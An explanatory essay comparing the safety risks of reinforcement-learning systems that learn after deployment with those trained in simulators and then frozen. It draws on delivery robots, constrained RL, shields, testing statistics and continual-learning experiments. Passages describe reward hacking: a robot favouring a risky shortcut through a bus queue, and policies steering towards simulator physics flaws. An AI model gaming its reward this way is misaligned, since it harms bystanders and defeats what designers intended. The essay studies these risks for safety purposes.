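# Learning after deployment or training in simulators: the safety risks of each, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable

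## What it means for a system to learn after deployment

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. Developers usually run this training in a simulator, a software imitation of the world, and fix the system's behaviour before they release it. They can also let it keep learning after release. A fixed system is unprepared for whatever the simulator left out. A system that keeps learning can drift away from the behaviour its developer tested, and some of its mistakes while learning affect real people.

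Food delivery robots show the problem on a small scale. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanVerse*, turned 32 city-tour videos from YouTube into 160 simulated street scenes and trained a robot's policy in them. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a trained system chooses its actions. This policy used camera images and the robot's position relative to its goal, but no map. The researchers loaded it unchanged onto a delivery robot from the Californian company Coco Robotics and tested it on 16 real routes averaging 24.6 metres. The robot reached its goal in 77.1% of runs. On a 337-metre trip, a human operator had to intervene twice.

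When the researchers trained the same learning method in streets that software had assembled from a few fixed templates, it did much worse, succeeding in 18.8% of runs on the same robot. Most of that difference presumably comes from the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between a simulator and the real setting, together with the loss of performance or safety that it causes. Better simulated streets narrowed the gap here, though tests on 16 short routes are weak evidence of how a robot would perform over a winter of deliveries. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco's robots spend about a week mapping each new city before launch, including its construction zones. But construction zones move, and when Jones wrote in February, a blizzard had just left New York's walking paths under piles of snow. A city is a changing environment, one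 whose behaviour, users or goals shift over time.

The robot in the *UrbanVerse* tests had to reach its goal without hitting anything or leaving the walkable surface. A designer has to turn wishes like these into numbers: so many points for each metre of progress, say, and a deduction for each collision. As François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

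r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a collision ten steps away counts about 35% as much as a collision now.

These numbers are meant to express what the designer wants, but they can do so badly. Suppose each minute saved earns 1 point and each collision loses 10. A shortcut through a bus queue that saves two minutes and hits someone one time in ten scores 2 − 1 = 1 on average, so training will favour it. This is a simple case of reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. One remedy is a safety constraint, a stated limit on harm or rule-breaking that the designers keep separate from the reward, so that saved minutes cannot make up for extra collisions.

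To find out which actions earn reward, the system also has to try some whose results are uncertain, which is called exploration. François-Lavet and colleagues describe a common method in which the system takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. A random swerve that is harmless in a simulator may hit someone on a sidewalk.

### From frozen systems to continuous learning

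A frozen system's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, do not change while it is in use. Many of the field's best-known successes worked this way. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list the Go program AlphaGo, the racing program GT Sophy, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They think freezing was good enough because the setting was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or confined. Freezing is permanently good enough for a few tasks, such as checkers, where an engine that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn.

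More often the freeze is temporary. Under periodic retraining, the developer replaces the system with a new version that it has trained and tested away from users. Behdin and colleagues depict the system's performance over time as a sawtooth. Performance declines as the world changes until it falls below a level that human experts have set, then rises again when a new version is introduced.

The main language models are updated through periodic retraining. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer in Transformer, describes the parameters of frontier models as frozen from release, so telling a chatbot it did well does not change the network. Behdin and colleagues report that most providers release a new model every few months. Coco Robotics (2026) announced that its new model, Coco 2, practises in simulated streets before it leaves the warehouse, and that data from the working fleet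 is then used to improve the software. This is closer to periodic retraining than to a robot that updates itself while it works, although a press release is weak evidence for either.

Robots can also learn more directly from their work. Robots in a fleet differ slightly in their cameras and mechanics, so a policy trained on data from the whole fleet may be imprecise on any one of them. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy for food delivery robots, in which researchers adjust the policy to the individual robot using human interventions they collected during its deployment.

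Some online services update much faster. The coding assistant Cursor Tab releases new versions throughout the day, trained on users' responses to its suggestions. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and revises its estimates in real time based on the outcomes. Behdin and colleagues present both as examples for others to follow, and they complain that many services with reliable feedback, such as clicks or revenue, still use fixed policies.

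A system can also change its behaviour without changing its parameters. Transformer explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. This information can change Claude's answers even though the network stays the same. Google's Titans design changes only some of its parameters. It attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module updates its own parameters whenever its input differs from what it predicted.

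A system learns after deployment when it changes its parameters or lasting memory from its experience in use, with little or no separate approval of each change. Whether each change is approved matters more than how quickly the system changes. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a kind of adaptation, but they distinguish it from learning after deployment by whether human judgement or the system's own rule triggers an update. For safety, it also matters whether anyone tested the new version before it reached the public. A company that releases an update every two hours is still retraining if it runs a full set of checks on each one. Robots that keep unchecked notes on how to cross a road are learning after deployment, even if their parameters never change. A predetermined change plan falls between retraining and learning after deployment. The developer describes how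 its product may change after approval and how it will test each change, and a regulator approves that description in advance.

François-Lavet and colleagues use "online learning" to mean that data arrives in sequence and the system updates as it goes. The term causes some confusion because this can happen entirely inside a simulator, without any customers.

Language models may not stay fixed after deployment. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep building on earlier knowledge, would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed that the lack of it is a major bottleneck.

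### Why developers want learning in use, and why they hesitate

The most obvious reason to want a system to learn after deployment is that simulators are incomplete. Friction and mass are hard to model precisely, rendered images differ from what a camera sees, and real sensors and motors respond with delays. Designers can train against some of this by varying the simulated world, as *UrbanVerse* did by making five versions of every street. People are harder to simulate. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at Coco, tested nine navigation models in simulated streets, including scenes in which pedestrians react to the robot. Nearly all the models struggled with complex pedestrian behaviour and with gestures. On long routes the best of them failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, or about once every 147 metres. Failures include collisions, leaving the path and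 getting stuck, so the figure is not an injury rate, but it suggests that a robot may still have a lot to learn when it reaches a real street.

Conditions also change after release. The robots' wheels wear down, and snow covers the ramps. A city may change its rules on where robots can drive, which changes what counts as driving well. The robots can also change their own surroundings, if pedestrians learn to step around them or children learn to block them. Some situations never came up in training. Behdin and colleagues group the changes after deployment in much this way. They conclude, and also argue formally, that a system that still receives a trustworthy reward in use should never stop learning from it.

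That condition of trust is hard to meet outside a simulator. Software can register every collision in a simulation, but a robot vacuum cleaner in somebody's home gets feedback only occasionally, as Behdin and colleagues concede, and a failing sensor can corrupt what it learns. Users can also corrupt a system's learning deliberately, and according to Transformer, bad actors could easily make a chatbot racist if it updated itself on everyone's feedback. Well-meaning users could do damage too, through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills or safe habits when it trains on something new. The network holds old and new knowledge in the same parameters, so new training can overwrite what was there. A delivery robot that practised on snow for a month, for example, might get worse at stopping for kerbs.

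A developer can test a fixed policy at length and catalogue the ways it fails. After an update, that catalogue describes an earlier system, which is why some researchers hold that safety evaluations expire. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran a long series of experiments switching between policies before the global launch. Behdin and colleagues respond that a frozen policy is not a safe alternative, since it either degrades or needs human intervention, which brings its own risks. Their argument shows that freezing a policy carries risk, but whether learning carries less depends on the system, where it is used and what people count as harm.

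### Acceptable risk and the people exposed to it

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Jones reports that Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on roads and bike lanes, while the company gives a top speed of about 5 miles per hour for its robots in Chicago. If the robots weigh the same, the faster one hits with nearly seven times the energy, so the risk goes up even if collisions become no more frequent.

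Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that two delivery robots, one from Coco and one from its competitor Serve Robotics, shattered glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that the companies said nobody was hurt and that Coco took on the cost of the repair. Coco had only begun to investigate the cause, so its crash is not evidence against training in simulators in general. Coco called it the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

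Coco expects to have thousands of robots by the end of 2026. If 3,000 of them each covered ten miles a day (an invented figure), they would travel a million miles every 33 days. At one crash per million miles, that would mean roughly one broken shelter a month. That rate may well not hold, because one crash is too few to estimate it precisely, and because at least some of the miles behind the estimate were covered with remote human drivers, on whom the new model no longer relies.

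More testing would give a better estimate of the rate, but it would not settle whether one shelter a month is acceptable. A risk threshold settles that in advance by setting a level of likelihood and severity that the system must not exceed. Where nobody can estimate the risk well, a developer or regulator may use a capability threshold as a stand-in, which is a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. This might be a language model's ability to break into well-defended computer networks unaided, or a delivery robot's ability to leave the sidewalk and drive on the road. Checking whether a robot can do that is much easier than predicting how many people it will hurt, but the threshold is useful only to the extent that the ability correlates with the harm.

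Stating an acceptable level of harm is hard because frozen and learning systems spread their harm differently over time. Suppose a frozen fleet hits two people a month in its first year and six a month in its second, as the city changes. A learning fleet hits six a month in its first year, while it explores, and two a month in its second. Each fleet hits 96 people in all. A threshold of five in any one month rules out both fleets, the learning one at once and the frozen one a year later, while a threshold of five a month averaged over the two years allows both. Even if the learning fleet hit only 80 people, those it hit in the first year would have been harmed so that the streets could become safer for others, probably without being asked. A language model that learns can expose more people to harm, because many users share one set of parameters and a bad update can reach people whose own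 conversations had nothing to do with it.

The people exposed to the risk are often not the customers. Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman, asked after the crashes, "What do our residents gain?", and said that constituents in his ward had overwhelmingly opposed more robots there. According to Fox Business, the mayor replied that the pilot programme exists to evaluate performance and find what needs improving, a view that makes residents part of the test. In Glendale, California, the city council approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, under agreements that allow cancellation on 30 days' notice, Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. The mayor and one other member voted against it. The vote limits the number of robots and the length of the pilot, but the operators still decide how the robots learn unless the city writes that into the agreements too.

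## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Researchers usually build a safety constraint into reinforcement learning by giving the system a second score. Besides earning reward, the system runs up a cost whenever it does harm, for example 1 for each collision and 0 at every other step. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

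E is the expected value, the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The costs at successive steps are c₀, c₁ and so on, and d is the highest expected cost the policy may cause. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular formulations of safe reinforcement learning. It rules out the shortcut through the bus queue only if the expected collisions would exceed d. Below d, collisions don't count against a policy, so if two policies both stay within the limit and the riskier one is faster, training will pick the riskier one.

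Somebody has to choose the limit d, because the mathematics does not produce it. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) includes it in the problem definition, along with the possible situations and actions, and *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it a "pre-defined threshold". Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) state its meaning more openly in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, where the limit specifies "how much expected damage we are willing to tolerate", for example fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles. The algorithm would run just as well with a limit a thousand times higher. Somebody also has to decide which harms count as costs.

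### Average limits and absolute limits

A limit on expected cost permits harm as long as it is rare enough. Some designers want a stricter limit, and Wachi and colleagues set out seven versions of the constraint. One caps the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state during a run. A much stricter one requires the cost at every step to stay below a threshold with probability 1.

The versions are related because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If a designer keeps that expected number to at most 0.001 per trip, the chance of any unsafe step on a trip is also at most 0.001. An expected cost of exactly zero amounts to a ban, since costs are never negative. The difference between a very small d and zero is still important for a system that learns by trial.

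To learn from its own experience that rolling off a kerb in front of a bus is harmful, a robot has to do it, or something similar enough, at least once. An average limit allows a few such trials, but an absolute limit allows none, so the robot cannot learn this way. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only if someone supplies knowledge from outside.

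Many algorithms handle the limit with a penalty. They train on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the expected cost is above d and lowering it when the expected cost is below d. As Held and colleagues point out, penalty methods guarantee the constraint only at convergence, when training has finished. The policy may break the limit many times before then, which hardly matters in a simulator but means real collisions on a sidewalk. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore starts from the requirement that constraints also hold almost surely during training. Its intended uses include healthcare and planetary exploration.

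### What a shield needs to know

A shield, a separate program between the learner and the world, can supply the outside knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one kind that gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice and another that replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, the designers first write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule might be that whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds. They also build a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds. The system wins if it stays out of unsafe states whatever the environment does. Solving the game identifies all the states from which the environment could force a violation,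 and the shield blocks any action that leads to one of them.

A shield has to plan ahead and intervene before anything looks wrong, because some harms can only be prevented early. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield's protection does not depend on how the learner works or how much it has learned. A shield can make learning after deployment as safe as running a frozen policy for the harms its rules describe, and this is the strongest guarantee that theory offers here.

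The guarantee holds only if the coarse model is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real surroundings might do. The model does not need exact probabilities, so it is easier to build than a full simulator. But if it assumes that a delivery robot can stop within two metres, and ice stretches that to five, the shield will approve actions that end in a collision. The proof is still valid, but only for conditions in which the robot can stop within two metres. The shield also does not prevent harms that its rules don't cover.

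Held and colleagues need less advance knowledge and settle for a limit on average damage. Their method is for a robot arm that learned in simulation and has to adapt to the real world. The arm starts out weak and gets stronger as it proves itself. Their rule is

pᵤ × T ≤ D

where pᵤ is the probability that the arm violates a safety condition, T is the maximum torque of its motors, and D is the damage limit. The starting torque is lower than D, so the limit holds even if every run goes wrong. After some trials, the method measures pᵤ, adds an estimate of how much the next update could raise it, and resets the torque. If D is 0.5, the measured rate is 10% and the update could add 5 percentage points, the new torque limit is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3.

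Held and colleagues apply their limit at every update, not only at the end. They must assume that a violation at low torque does proportionately less damage, that the robot can detect a violation, and that they do not underestimate the next update's effect. For a delivery robot, speed could take the place of torque. A similar variable is harder to find for software that recommends drug doses, because a dose that is too low can also harm the patient.

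Wachi and colleagues mention another approach, which requires that the learner can return to its safe starting state. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that any state can eventually lead to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption is false for a robot that sinks in a river and can't get out. Requiring a way back prevents such mistakes only if the system knows beforehand which moves it can reverse, and it may not be able to learn this safely by trial.

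### How errors in a simulator add up

A developer who trains under a cost limit in a simulator measures the cost there, and it may be higher in the real world. Theory can bound the difference if somebody knows how wrong the simulator is. Suppose that, for every situation and action, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most ε in total variation, meaning that at most a fraction ε of the probability is on the wrong outcomes. Suppose also that each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator scores it correctly.

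Let Δ be the largest possible error in a policy's discounted cost, from any starting situation. The current step costs the same in both worlds. At the next step, at most ε of the probability leads to the wrong place. The worst that a wrong place can do is turn a future without any cost into one that costs 1 at every step, a difference of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Since this lies one step ahead, it contributes at most γε/(1−γ). From then on the two worlds can again disagree by up to Δ, also discounted by γ. So

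Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γΔ, which rearranges to Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, while the highest possible cost is 100. A simulator that is wrong about one outcome in a thousand can therefore misjudge a policy's cost by almost a tenth of the maximum. A developer could not use this simulator to guarantee a cost of at most d = 5, because even a policy with zero simulated cost might have a cost of 9.9 on the street.

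This formula, known as the simulation lemma, is slightly too pessimistic. It allows another ε of the full probability to go astray at every step, even after the two worlds have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two worlds still overlap. At least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap survives each step, and this gives a bound of

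1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

The new formula gives about 9.0 in the example. The difference is larger for a poor simulator. With ε = 0.02, the older formula gives 198, which is uninformative because the maximum possible is 100, while the new one gives about 66.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no general bound can be lower, by constructing two small worlds that reach it. In their example, expressed in terms of penalties, a robot in the simulator stays on the sidewalk forever and incurs no penalty. In reality, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of falling into a state where it incurs a penalty of 1 at every step from then on. The worst case for a simulator is therefore a rare and permanent failure that it leaves out.

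The possible loss doubles when the developer also uses the simulator to choose the policy. The simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's score and underestimate the best policy's, each by up to 9.0 points, so the robot may score up to 18 points less than it would have with the best policy.

In practice, ε is hard to establish. The bound requires a value that holds for every situation and action, but developers who fit a simulator to data usually minimise its average error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) warns that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition. A training algorithm searches for high scores, so it may learn to steer towards that transition repeatedly, a form of reward hacking that exploits flaws in the simulator's physics.

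Dann and colleagues propose building simulators with two competing algorithms. One looks for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score, the other corrects the simulator for that policy, and they alternate. In their control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. The method still needs data from the real setting to make its corrections, and these may be out of date once the setting changes.

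### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues begin with four sources of change: the system's own effects on its surroundings, outside changes such as wear, revised goals, and situations that did not occur in training. The last group includes very rare and very damaging events that the system may have treated as impossible.

Their formal argument assumes that the world is too complex for any policy the system could practically reach to be the best one in every situation, and that a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment. They use an existing definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop searching for a better policy. If both assumptions hold, an agent that stops searching settles for a policy that further experience could have improved, so it is not among the best. In their own example of a simulated pendulum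 with a slowly rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps working.

The argument compares frozen policies with the best possible learner, and if its premises hold, its conclusion follows almost from the definition of "best". But "best" here means best on a chosen measure of performance, usually reward, and the argument puts no limit on the harm a system may do while it searches. A company also has to compare frozen policies with the learner it can actually build, which may forget old skills or misread a failing sensor.

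In their reply, Behdin and colleagues point out that frozen policies carry risks too, and argue that research on safe reinforcement learning treats adaptation as necessary for safety. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner misbehaves. They also cite the paper on shielding by Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield makes learning safer, but it relies on a model of the surroundings that someone built beforehand. Of the four changes listed, unforeseen situations are the most likely to fall outside that model. Such situations can make a frozen policy fail as well, but Behdin and colleagues don't explain how a learner would be protected from its own experiments.

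In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) criticises both training in simulators and learning after deployment. He argues that a simulator will never reproduce everything that matters, so however long the training, some risk remains that the system will do something extremely harmful once it is in use. A system that keeps exploring after release will sometimes take actions other than the best it knows, and a few of those could be catastrophic. Its makers will also have less control over what it learns from, as Microsoft found when users taught its chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. A trustworthy reward, the second premise of Behdin and colleagues, would help with bad data but not with catastrophic exploration, because the system would receive even a perfectly accurate reward for a fatal action only after someone had died.

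Barrington proposes to forbid certain acts absolutely, whatever value they might produce, and to let the system keep learning about everything else. He thinks little would be lost, since an act like killing many people is very unlikely to be right and there is hardly anything to gain from trying it.

Almost every act carries some risk of killing someone, so a system that accepted no such risk could not drive to the supermarket. Barrington proposes multiplying the probability of a forbidden harm by its severity and rounding the result to the nearest multiple of some number. If that number is 0.001 deaths, anything below 0.0005 counts as zero, and the system may weigh the benefits in the ordinary way. A road crossing with a one-in-ten-million risk of death falls well below that threshold.

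But ten million such crossings add up to one expected death, even though the risk of each rounds to zero. Barrington recognises the problem and suggests finer rounding for a system that has already taken risks. The rule then depends on a running total of risk, much like the budget d in a constrained decision problem. For a fleet that learns together, someone would also have to decide whether each robot keeps its own total or they all share one. Barrington says that the context determines the rounding number, so a person still has to set it, and in doing so chooses how much risk even an absolute prohibition tolerates.

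### Frozen, learning and retrained systems compared

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between freezing a system and letting it keep learning. Suppose a frozen system starts with 1.0 failures per 100,000 trips, and its failure rate rises by 0.2 each month as its surroundings change. A system that learns in use has extra failures from exploration but adapts to the changes, so its rate stays at 1.8. The frozen system reaches 1.8 after four months, and after that the learning system has the lower rate.

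The total numbers of failures take longer to become equal. If the number of trips is the same each month, the frozen system's average failure rate after t months is 1.0 + 0.1t, which reaches 1.8 at month eight, when the totals match. An operator who plans to replace the whole fleet after six months would therefore have fewer failures with the frozen system, even though the learner would have the lower failure rate by then.

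Periodic retraining does better than both. If the developer replaces the frozen system every four months and each new version starts at 1.0 again, the rate rises to 1.8 by the end of each cycle and averages 1.4. The table gives the average failures per 100,000 trips since launch.

| Months since launch | Frozen | Learning in use | Retrained every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
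| 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Retraining would lose its advantage if the developer retrained only every eight months, if the surroundings changed twice as fast, or if each new version started at 1.4 because the developer's data lagged behind conditions on the street. A learner that got its own rate below 1.4 would also do better than retraining. Still, the example shows that the argument for never stopping learning is weaker against a system that is regularly retrained than against one that nobody updates. Behdin and colleagues object to retraining mainly because people decide when to do it, so performance suffers in between, but that loss is small if people retrain often enough.

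All these figures are averages in which a scratched bumper and a death each count as one failure. If a tenth of the retrained system's failures caused serious injury but only a twentieth of the learner's did, the retrained system would seriously injure people more often (0.14 times per 100,000 trips, against 0.09), even though it fails less often.

Weighting each failure by its severity helps, but the average weighted harm can still be the same for many minor harms as for one disaster. Suppose one fleet causes 14 harms of size 1 in every million trips, and another causes a single harm of size 14. Both average 14 per million trips. Conditional value-at-risk, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the expected value within the worst tail of outcomes, distinguishes them. Over the worst one in a million trips, it is 1 for the first fleet and 14 for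 the second. Somebody again has to choose how much of the tail to include.

Irreversible harm is a deeper problem. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that average reward is a sound measure only when the long-run average does not depend on where the system starts, and that irreversible failures violate this condition. A learner that has destroyed itself cannot use what it learned, and its good record in the second year does not help a pedestrian it killed in the first month. For such harms, the month at which two curves cross is a poor guide to which system to prefer.

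### How much testing a safety claim needs

The comparison assumed known failure rates, but developers have to estimate them from trips, and establishing a very low rate takes a great many trips. If each trip fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05/ln(1−p), which is about 3/p for small p.

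*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons, but in reverse. A surgeon who has done n operations without a particular complication can say only that its true rate is probably below 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

The delivery robots in the example would have to complete 300,000 trips without a failure to show that their failure rate is below 1.0 per 100,000 trips. Robots with a true rate of exactly 1.0 would pass that test only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, they would need a true rate of less than a quarter of the limit. If one failure occurs during the test, the number of trips required rises to about 4.7/p, or 470,000.

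In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish before release that self-driving cars are safe from fatal crashes. The cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles of driving can provide useful evidence about their rates.

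One response is to release autonomous cars earlier and learn from how they drive on public roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports research suggesting that this would improve the cars faster and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The benefit depends on using that experience to update the software, and test results from an earlier version are weaker evidence about the updated one.

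Under the 3/p rule, supporting a claimed failure rate of p takes 3/p trials without a failure. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains that the trials must be independent and the probability of failure constant. An update can raise or lower that probability. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the strict conclusion that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. A fleet that made 30,000 trips a day would need ten days without a failure to support a claim of one failure per 100,000 trips. If it updated its software every night, the count would restart each morning and never reach the required 300,000 trips.

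Assuming a constant probability is a problem for frozen systems too. In the example, the frozen system's rate rises by 0.2 a month even though its software doesn't change, so a test from January overstates its safety in June. An unchanged version number can make old evidence look more relevant than it is. Failures may also not be independent, particularly when many robots share one set of parameters and a single bad update makes them all fail on the same day.

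Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update changes very little. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), current practice tends to reuse such evidence in full or discard it, and the paper proposes counting part of it. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can justify about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those statements. An earlier study of autonomous vehicles, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), used this method to link the failure rates before and after a change of software version or location.

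In a simplified example, an assessor who gave half weight to 300,000 earlier trips would ask for only 150,000 new ones. But the assessor cannot derive that weight from the statistics, and needs independent grounds for believing that the old record still applies or that the new version is no worse than the old. For neural networks, one reason to doubt this is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A developer who tests each version before release can check for such losses, but this check may not happen when a system updates itself without separate approval.

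*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a deployment starts with little exposure and expands in stages as evidence of safe operation accumulates. If this were applied strictly to a system that learns, every substantially new version would have to run on a small number of vehicles until it had built up its own record. The rest of the fleet would have to run the older version in the meantime, so the operator would be back to periodic retraining.

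## Experiments with simulated and physical robots

A system that learns under a limit on average harm may exceed the limit many times before training ends, and may later forget how to stay within it. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to measure how often each of these happens in three simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed while they learned.

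### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Two of the robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", earn reward for running east. They incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second for the half-cheetah and 2.62 for the ant. After every million simulated steps, the researchers remove legs or put them back. The half-cheetah loses its front or back leg, and the ant loses both front or both back legs. Each robot goes through eight phases, and every condition occurs at least twice, so the researchers can check how much the learner has retained.

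The third robot is an arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands in the way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. Knocking the mug over doesn't end the attempt, and in theory the arm could set it upright again.

Coursey and colleagues compared eight learning methods. The baseline, PPO, is a widely used form of reinforcement learning that optimizes only the reward. Three constrained methods, CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, are designed to also keep the expected cost below a limit. Two others, PPO+EWC (explained below) and experience replay, are meant to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes stored experience from earlier conditions into each update. The researchers designed the last two methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, to limit cost and prevent forgetting. They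 ran each method with five different random seeds.

The table shows each method's average cost per task during training and how often the arm succeeded. The costs are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Half-cheetah, cost | Ant, cost | Arm, cost | Arm, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
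| CPPO-PID | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| PPO+EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79% |

Experience replay is missing because it ran out of memory on the ant and the arm. Its cost on the half-cheetah was only 667, mainly because it barely learned to run.

Safe EWC did best on the ant. Its cost was about a third of CPO's and a thirtieth of PPO's, while its reward was almost the same as CPO's and 18% lower than PPO's. The half-cheetah result is less convincing. Safe EWC's cost averaged 393 with a standard deviation of 452 across seeds and tasks, so its lead over CPO may be due to chance.

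The arm results show that a low cost can be misleading. Safe EWC's cost was less than half of CPO's, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button has few opportunities to knock over a mug. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and almost never completed a task. A company couldn't sell a robot that finishes one job in seven, and would probably weaken the safety penalty until the robot finished more of them.

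The researchers also measured forgetting, defined as the drop in performance when a condition returned, relative to the learner's earlier gain on that condition. On the half-cheetah, forgetting was 0.59 for CPO, 0.24 for PPO and 0.18 for Safe EWC. CPO was fairly good at limiting harm but forgot the most. On the ant, most methods forgot very little because they were still improving when the experiment ended.

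### How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, tries to prevent catastrophic forgetting by making some of a network's parameters harder to change than others.

When training on the first task ends, the algorithm saves a copy of the parameters. It then runs the finished policy for a while and records which action the policy takes in each situation. Coursey and colleagues use the last episode for this. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates how strongly a tiny change would alter the log-probability of those actions, squares the result and averages it over the recording. This average, the parameter's Fisher information, measures how much the old behaviour depends on that parameter.

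On the next task, training minimises the sum

loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its saved value and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. Here λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. If λ is 1, moving a parameter by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the sum when its Fisher information is 10, but only 0.002 when its Fisher information is 0.1. Training will therefore solve the new task mostly by changing parameters that hardly mattered for the old one. In this version of the method, each further task adds another penalty, so the network has less and less freedom to learn.

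Ordinary EWC protects whatever the policy has learned, including speeding. On the ant, PPO+EWC had a higher cost than PPO, although the difference is within the spread of the results. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward before training, so the behaviour it preserves is already cautious. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and lowers the Fisher information of parameters responsible for high-cost actions, so that later training can overwrite them more easily. This did little for safety, presumably because making unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite does not reward the policy for replacing it with safe behaviour.

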